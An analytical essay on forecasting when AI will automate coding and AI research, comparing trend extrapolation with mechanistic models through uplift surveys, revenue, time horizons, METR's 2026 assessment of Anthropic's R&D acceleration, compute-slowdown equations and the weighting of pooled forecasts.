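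The doubling time comes mainly from comparing two Anthropic surveys, which put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. The later survey concerned the Mythos preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend, and correcting for this raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt believed uplift was growing more slowly.

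These surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The first figure is a median among the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues argue that even if staff exaggerate, the doubling time is right as long as the exaggeration hasn't grown much. But this holds exactly only if staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. The first figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth. For example, if staff overstate uplift itself by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus 1 has grown 56-fold instead of twelvefold.

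A reader of the update raised a different objection, that speeding up human coders, however much, does not show that AI can work without them. If people still have to do 5% of the original work and AI does the rest instantly, uplift is 20x, but a lab without engineers would produce nothing.

The full model partly addresses this by treating AC as the point where AI can do every coding task. The forecasters set today's uplift and how quickly it is rising, and the equations determine how much effective compute full automation will take. The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so it can reach 100%, which it cannot do in Kwa's model. The median uplift at full automation is 32, but the forecasters use 20 in the simple version because AI could also do some tasks less efficiently than humans but still well enough.

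### Revenue, and how the forecasters set the weights

The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which the forecasters relate to capability on Epoch AI's index. In the past, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters set the index at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. A slowdown in compute would slow that rise and therefore revenue growth, an effect that a simple plot of revenue against time would leave out.

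Forecasters who extrapolate revenue have to guess how much a company would earn when it achieves an automated coder (AC). If that is 30 times its present revenue, the company would reach it in 18 months at tenfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow, and uses a current rate of five- to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, it would take 23 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research.

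The overall forecast is a linear pool of the forecasts from the three anchors. Each forecaster chooses their own weights, and uplift gets the most weight. The project favours uplift because its value at AC is clearer than the values of the other two anchors, and because uplift minus 1 seems to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizon does. The project also notes that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

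These weights have no track record, because a forecaster can't use stacking or past errors to weight forecasts of an event that has never happened. Forecasters could score predictions of each anchor's next value, such as uplift or revenue in six months. That would test the trend, but not the guess about where on the trend AC lies.

For now the weights make little difference, because the three anchors give similar dates. If two of them are six months apart, moving 20 percentage points of weight from one to the other shifts the pooled mean by about five weeks. The weights would matter much more if their dates were further apart.

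### Adjusting the result by judgement

The forecasters adjust the pool to reach their final forecasts. The next table gives these forecasts for AC in August 2026. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
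| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo changed the model's output least, moving it one month earlier and narrowing it slightly. Lifland moved his later, as he had in 2025, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. This is almost the same as adding another forecast to the pool. If the model gets six-sevenths of the weight and the rest goes to a forecast that gives AC no chance before 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035, the results are

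6/7 × 70% = 60%

and

6/7 × 90% + 1/7 × 20% = 80%.

Halstead made the adjustment as if there were about a one in seven chance that the model was badly wrong and that AC was much further away.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, although they share a model and have discussed it for years. Some of the gap comes from their different parameters. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes the largest part of the rest to a "pure vibes-level difference". When they extrapolate the progress of coding agents intuitively, Kokotajlo expects an AC in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland expects one later. The choice of anchor therefore affected these forecasts less than which of the two was forecasting.

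### Do three anchors count as three pieces of evidence?

Kokotajlo chose the parameters without working out the results in his head. He was struck that the three anchors "independently" gave basically the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident.

The three anchors are only partly independent. Each sets the effective compute that AC requires, and the same simulation of compute, labour and algorithms then converts that requirement into a date. If the forecasters have overestimated the supply of chips, all three dates are too early by a similar amount. Agreement between the anchors is some evidence that the compute requirement is right, but it isn't evidence that the simulation is right.

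The three trends also draw on the same recent events. AI models that complete longer coding tasks speed up engineers and bring in revenue from customers who pay for coding agents, so a temporary burst of progress would make all three trends too steep. The same people also guessed the parameters of all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

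A formula for averages shows how much this could matter. If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. For three anchors with a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.15. The second and third anchors together would then add about as much as a seventh of an independent forecast. Nobody has measured the correlation, but with this much in common it is unlikely to be low.

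If three forecasts have the same median and width, their linear pool does too, so their agreement does not narrow it. Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution by hand, but only slightly, and the shared simulation is a good reason to keep the change small.

### Using a scenario as a yardstick

Kokotajlo also compared the date with a fourth method, which tracks how fast the world is moving through the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario begins in April 2025 and automates coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. If reality moves at a fraction p of that pace, the date is

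2025.25 + 1.75/p.

At 75% of the pace, AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo made the first estimate of p in February 2026 by grading the scenario's predictions for 2025. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI making about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. AI's speed-up of research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

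The estimated pace was 58% to 66% when averaged over categories of prediction and 75% when averaged over individual predictions, whose median was 84%. The choice of method alone moves the forecast date for AC between April 2028 and May 2027. The forecasters preferred the first method and settled on about 65%, then raised their estimate as more data arrived, reaching 70% to 90% by August.

Trend extrapolation assumes that the pace will stay constant, but a mechanistic model can account for expected changes in it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the research workforce to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to allow for this, their forecast for full coding automation moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

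The pace also depends on what the graders measure. The scenario's 80% time horizons were more than 110 times as long as the figures Naam took from work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's forecasts of benchmark results and revenue have been far more accurate than its account of what AI can do in everyday research. Performance in everyday research is arguably the better test of a forecast of when a lab could dismiss its engineers.

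### The November 2026 update

Three months after the three anchors had agreed, METR's report on Anthropic cast doubt on the forecast. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the company's twofold acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that at less than 4%.

They responded by combining data and mechanism in another way. They kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate, which is a form of Bayesian updating. The forecast comes from what happens next in the remaining simulations. They compared the result with several simple extrapolations. The dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would let a lab replace all its human researchers. This milestone comes later than AC.

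| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
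| Exponential trend in speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it is the only one that lets further automation speed up progress. Its date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this rules out many of the simulations with faster growth. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

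Filtering has a weakness when the observation is this surprising. It would keep fewer than 400 of 10,000 of Kokotajlo's simulations, those with the most extreme parameters. If something missing from the model caused the surprise, filtering would still attribute it to those parameters and project them forward. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model that might explain the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

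Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes more compute for experiments as one such cause. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out experimental compute. A lab has good reason to give its researchers more of this compute as they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the usual amount would make progress 1.24 times as fast, which is about a third of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale. That would weaken METR's case for attributing the acceleration to AI. But Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help, and for that it would have to more than double.

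Tadepalli also doubts the reported speed-ups that some of the extrapolations rely on. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12-fold. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. That question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, though, so the figure excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

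Others accepted the direction of the update but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

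## What happens when the drivers of a trend change?

A trend line and a mechanistic model would disagree if compute started to grow more slowly or if AI sped up the research that improves AI. Researchers have modelled a slowdown in compute growth, and METR has looked for such a speedup in research inside Anthropic.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues base their prediction that the time horizon would slow in proportion to compute on an equation for the efficiency of algorithms, A:

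dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, and λ measures how much faster research goes with more of it. As in Kwa's model, β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles at a steady rate too, λ/β times as fast. If training compute grows at the same rate as E, then

growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

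With the same algorithms, 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by γ per cent. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon almost three times as long. They can forecast without separate values for λ and β, because dividing past growth in the time horizon by past growth in compute gives the whole multiplier. They calculated that ratio for OpenAI, reconstructing its compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data.

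The ratio will hold only if γ stays constant. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% once they allowed for how efficiently each model's developer divided compute between model size and training text. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

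A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose a milestone is n doublings away, each doubling takes d months, and after s months growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate. The delay is

(n × d − s) × (1/k − 1).

A slowdown delays later milestones more. If the doubling time is seven months and the growth rate halves after two years, a milestone four doublings away comes four months late, and one eight doublings away comes 32 months late. This is why the study's delay for month-long tasks is four years at 50% success but seven years at 80%, which AI reaches later.

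Whitfill and colleagues also tried two changes to the model. Adding human researchers only slightly weakened the effect of halving compute growth, which then cut the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The other change was to let γ fall as compute grows, since there are hints from the largest models that it might. Week-long tasks then arrived seven years later than the trend line predicts, compared with two years later in the main version.

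Extrapolating from GPT-5's original measurement with a seven-month doubling time gives week-long tasks in January 2028, so the two versions imply roughly 2030 and 2035. AI models reportedly reached that level in November 2026. The time horizon therefore grew much faster than the model predicted, but this does not test the predicted effect of a slowdown, which was not due to start until about 2028. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would manage month-long tasks at 50% success by mid-2027, before the predicted start of the slowdown.

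### How soon a compute slowdown would show

Spending on compute is still growing quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028 and $2.6 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2029. Growth will probably have to slow around then, unless revenue keeps up.

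In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd put the growth of leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic starts with 20% of the total and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year, combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who extended the acceleration in the total would expect combined growth to pass tenfold a year, which cannot happen unless one of the companies grows faster than that.

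Anything that slows compute growth would take time to affect capabilities, and some causes would take longer than others:

- **Scarcer chips** would raise prices and reduce the compute that each new dollar buys. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a shortage would make their forecast too early even if spending stayed on course.
- **Falling share prices** would make it harder to raise money for future purchases. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote could be the biggest such sale ever. A company that can pay for compute from revenue is less exposed.
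- **Votes against data centres** would mainly stop buildings that had not yet opened. They would reduce compute only from the planned opening date, and only if the developer could not build elsewhere.

None of these would take away the chips that labs already use. A lab short of compute could also cut experiments rather than its largest training runs. Its next model would then be nearly as good as planned, but algorithmic progress would slow later.

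Algorithmic progress also takes time to adjust to a new rate of compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because they estimate that at recent growth rates, half of it happens within months. Suppose compute slows from doubling every seven months to every 14, and λ is 1, meaning that doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of research. By their equation, half of the slowdown in algorithmic progress happens within about eight months, and three-quarters within a year and a half.

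The change would take still longer to show up in the measurements. If the time horizon's doubling time also went from seven months to 14, the horizon would take 14 months to fall a factor of two below the old trend. METR's historical error bars are about that wide, so someone who relied only on the trend could miss the slowdown for more than a year after it began to affect capabilities.

### Mythos Preview: a step or a new slope?

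Acceleration is also hard to recognise at first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's previous trend on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and tried different dates for the bend between them. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the rate of progress nearly doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second estimate depended heavily on a single jump.

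The jump could also have been a step, with progress then continuing at the old rate from a higher level. A one-time increase in model size could have produced a step, since Mythos belongs to a new family of models above Opus, and so could a single research advance. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance, but did not disclose the details. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

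In April the two explanations fitted almost equally well. If the rate of progress had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, a model released in early April would be about five points above the old trend. A five-point step on the day of the announcement would put the model at the same level. By October, however, the faster rate would have added nearly seven points more than the step, and by April 2027 more than 13.

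Models released later in 2026 provided some of the missing evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but the unreleased models that METR saw do not fit that pattern. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and found that this fitted the data well. In this fit, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if dprkay allowed ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from an early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise, and that AECI may tend to produce straight lines because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models.

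dprkay's trend for recent Opus models, which excludes Mythos, rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos trend of 27 to 29. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, which is unlikely. Anthropic may have been using Mythos to train better Opus models, in which case part of their rapid progress was catching up and will end.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

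The internal scores came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had surprised the AI Futures Project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR produced the report. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

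METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It saw data on each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that progress on AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

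The next table shows how these differences affect the time needed to gain 30 points, which is about two years' progress at the old rate of 15.5 points a year.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the old rate | Months to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| A step only | 1.0 | 23 |
| METR, lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 21 |
| METR, including other developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| dprkay, step and new slope | 1.63 | 14 |
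| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 12 |
| METR, highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 8 |

The result depends more on whether the slope changed than on whether there was a step at Mythos. Adding a step to the new slope delays the result by two months, while a step with no change in slope delays it by 11 months.

The estimate of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning about a year later than OpenAI did. On this account, when progress across the industry sped up in 2024, the improvement came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

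This explanation would reconcile the two estimates, because the industry's earlier record already includes OpenAI's acceleration, while Anthropic's does not. A new training method would raise Anthropic's growth to a new steady rate, as happened at OpenAI. But if AI's help with research is responsible, better AI should speed up research further and the curve should keep steepening. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right, much as Epoch AI's six-month comparison of curves could not distinguish a pair of straight lines from steepening ones.

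The size of the acceleration also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic had put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The later estimate has an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has little statistical meaning.

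### Separating AI's help from everything else

Capabilities can improve faster because training compute grows faster or because algorithms improve faster. METR examined Anthropic's training compute and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. That left faster algorithmic progress, which could come from AI assistance, more or better researchers, more compute for experiments, or a new idea that made many other improvements possible.

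METR used staffing data, staff surveys and interviews to judge between these explanations. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Hiring was one possible factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

Staff opinions are weak evidence for the percentage. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. METR's previous research also showed that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. Researchers can explain in interviews what they think has changed, but they may overestimate AI's contribution for the same reasons.

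Readers cannot check most of the other evidence. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Some of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

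The redactions hinder mechanistic modelling more than trend extrapolation. A reader can refit METR's public graph, as dprkay did, and extrapolate the result. But a mechanistic model also requires the cause of the acceleration, and the main evidence for the 80% figure is secret. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation from the report.

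Whitfill and colleagues' equation offers a rough check from outside. A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so doubling the rise should double the time horizon's growth rate. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and experimental compute grows m times as fast as before, their model requires

1 + (λ/β) × m = 2 × (1 + λ/β).

If λ/β is 0.95, the value cited for OpenAI, m is about 3. If both kinds of compute had been growing fourfold a year, experimental compute would now have to grow almost 70-fold. Anthropic's total spending grew only about fourfold, so compute alone cannot plausibly explain a doubling. Researchers, AI assistance or a new training method must also have contributed, unless the measured acceleration is mostly noise.

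### How much faster must research have become?

If AI caused most of the doubling, it must have sped up research by considerably more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this in stages. Algorithms provide only part of the growth in effective compute, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If s is the share of growth that algorithms used to provide, and training compute stays on trend, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

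1 + 1/s.

With the growth rates in Kwa's February model, s is 0.63 and the answer is about 2.6. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour then has to become 2.6², or nearly seven, times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that some Anthropic staff have reported informally.

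A tenfold speed-up would be a large increase from earlier in the year. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic's staff even a fourfold speed-up across all their work, including meetings. In July, Kwa used the amount of code they were producing to estimate a 2.5-fold speed-up. Either AI's help grew very quickly after that, or something else contributed to the doubling.

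Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the missing factor is the extra compute for experiments that a lab would give its faster researchers. The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

The exponents add to 1, so multiplying both inputs by 2.6 makes progress 2.6 times as fast. An uplift close to Kwa's July estimate would be enough for the initial doubling if Anthropic had also raised experimental compute to 2.6 times its old trend.

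In this case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI reduces AI's direct share to 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is under half. Whether the 36% attributed to compute also counts as AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition, since the extra compute would have been less useful without AI to design and run experiments. The distinction matters for a forecast because if Anthropic could no longer increase its experimental compute, that part of the acceleration would fade even if AI assistance kept improving.

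Data on how labs divide their compute would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research AI itself performs. Both are among the main inputs to a mechanistic model, and outsiders currently have to guess them.

### If both drivers change at once

Compute growth may slow just as AI begins to do much more of the research. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour can show whether one change would offset the other. If g_C is the growth rate of compute and g_L that of research labour, the time horizon's long-run growth is

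γ × [ (1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × g_C + (λ/β) × α × g_L ],

where α is labour's share of the returns to research. They use an estimate for OpenAI of 0.67, and a human workforce that grows 1.6-fold a year.

Suppose compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which halves its exponential growth rate. Research labour would then have to grow 7.5-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. With the human workforce still growing 1.6-fold a year, AI's multiplier on that labour would have to grow 4.7-fold a year. A single tenfold speed-up, like the one Cotra infers, would make up for the slowdown for only about a year and a half.

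The result is very sensitive to labour's share. Kwa puts the share between 0.12 and 0.35, far below the estimate for OpenAI. If it were 0.23 and everything else stayed the same, research labour would have to grow more than 500-fold a year to offset the same slowdown.

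## Would election-style weighting work for AI forecasts?

Election-style weighting could work for AI forecasts that have a fixed date and a regularly measured outcome, such as the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of 2028. It is much less suited to forecasting when a milestone such as the Automated Coder will arrive. The next table compares both kinds of forecast with a presidential election forecast.

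| | Presidential election | Top ECI score on a set date | Arrival of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Past cases | About 20 with enough polls | Seven separate six-month periods since the start of 2023 | None |
| Current measurements | Polls on the same choice | Scores on the same index | Proxies such as coding uplift |
| What settles the question | An official count | Epoch AI's published score | Someone's judgement |

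### Why milestones don't fit

Forecasters can check how accurate polls were 100 days before past elections, but they can't test trend lines for the Automated Coder this way because no Automated Coder has existed.

People may also disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that she first thought this prediction had clearly failed, but later found the case more ambiguous.

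Some forecasting exercises deal with this by naming a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will reach this majority before 2100 and, if it happens, a date of 2050.

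A forecast like this covers both what AI will be able to do and what the panel will think of it, and the two are easy to confuse. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first report after readers pointed out that it had misframed a question of this kind.

A poll can also register any level of support from 0 to 100%, but a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* gives this as the reason for creating the ECI, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. ECI scores can also change because the method of estimating them changes, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method. Manifold's question about the top score in 2026 therefore resolves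 to the most recent official scores, but the person resolving it may adjust them if their meaning changes.

### Lead time in place of days to the election

For a question about the top ECI score on a set date, the weights can depend on lead time, as they depend on days to the election in a polling model. If the trend's errors grow faster with lead time than the mechanistic model's, a forecaster would give the trend more weight for near dates and the mechanistic model more weight for distant ones.

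The final weeks would still differ from those of an election, because late polls are usually close to the result, while the ECI record can jump whenever a company releases a model. On 1 September 2026 the record was 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had set in June, and Epoch AI's trend line was at about 165. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the line. Close to the deadline, knowing which models are about to come out may help more than either method.

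Weights that change with lead time also cause trouble if the forecaster wants an arrival date. Suppose the trend gives a milestone a 95% chance of arriving within two years and 97% within four, while a mechanistic model gives 20% and 28%. If the trend's weight is 0.50 at two years and 0.40 at four, the pooled probabilities are

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 20% = 57.5%

and

0.40 × 97% + 0.60 × 28% = 55.6%.

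The chance that the milestone has already arrived cannot fall over time, so these forecasts contradict each other. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the same weights for the whole arrival distribution, as the AI Futures Project does when it mixes its three anchors. Another option is to blend the growth that each method predicts for each year and add up the results, because a sum of gains never falls. This requires weights for yearly growth, which may differ from the best weights for the level.

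### A worked blend for the ECI

The numbers in this example are invented. The trend starts from the latest scores, so its error in the level has an SD of only 3 points, but its error in the slope has an SD of 4 points a year. The mechanistic model has to infer the level from compute and algorithms, which gives a level SD of 6. It knows more about why growth might change, so its slope SD is 3. If level and slope errors are independent, then after τ years the variances are

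trend: 3² + (4τ)²

and

mechanistic model: 6² + (3τ)².

The best weights for combining two forecasts follow from these variances and the correlation between the errors:

| Lead time | SD of trend | SD of mechanistic model | Weight on trend, independent errors | Weight on trend, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2 years | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
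| 4 years | 16.3 | 13.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The two methods are equally accurate at a lead time of just under two years. If their errors are correlated, the more accurate method gets even more weight, because the other adds less independent information. At six months, an error correlation above 0.58 would give the mechanistic model a negative weight.

The SDs invented for the trend are fairly close to the evidence. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, and it rises by 14 points a year. Its 90% interval for the start of 2027, seven months after the last model in the fit, runs from 166.2 to 176.4, which implies an SD of about 3 points. But this interval assumes that the line stays straight. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who had extended the old pace would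 have been 14 points too low after two years, so a slope SD of 4 may be too small.

Now suppose the trend predicts 14 points a year and the mechanistic model predicts 20, because it expects AI to speed up research. The predicted gains are:

| Lead time | Trend | Mechanistic model | Blend, independent errors | Blend, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 year | 14 | 20 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
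| 2 years | 28 | 40 | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| 4 years | 56 | 80 | 70.3 | 72.5 |

The two sets of weights are very different, but the blended forecasts never differ by more than about two points. The choice between multiplying the distributions and pooling them has a much larger effect. At four years, multiplying them gives an SD of 10 points, and a linear pool with the same weights gives 19. If the trend and mechanistic forecasts were centered on the same gain, the pool's SD would be 15, so the gap between them accounts for the other four points.

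### Why the errors would probably be correlated

A trend line and a mechanistic model of the ECI would share much of their data. Ho and colleagues use a single capability scale both to extrapolate progress and to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They work out how much of the rise in capability came from greater training compute and attribute the rest to better software.

An error in the measured rise then affects both forecasts. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, but true capability rises by only 10 because developers tune their models to the benchmarks. If compute accounts for 6 points, the researcher attributes 8 to algorithms when the right figure is 4. With steady compute growth, the mechanistic model predicts 6 + 8 = 14 points a year, the same as the trend. If the contribution from compute halves and algorithmic progress continues at the same pace, the model predicts 11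 when true capability will rise by 7, so its forecast is 4 points a year too high even though it correctly accounts for the slowdown.

In this case, a forecasting question about the published index would not reveal the error, because the index would also keep rising too fast. The error would become visible if developers stopped tuning their models to the benchmarks, or if the question were about real work.

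Compute is another shared input. Extrapolating a trend assumes that compute will keep growing as before, and many mechanistic models also extrapolate its growth for at least a few years. If chips run short, both forecasts will be too high. Basing the mechanistic model's compute forecast on separate evidence, such as chip orders and data centres under construction, can reduce this correlation between their errors.

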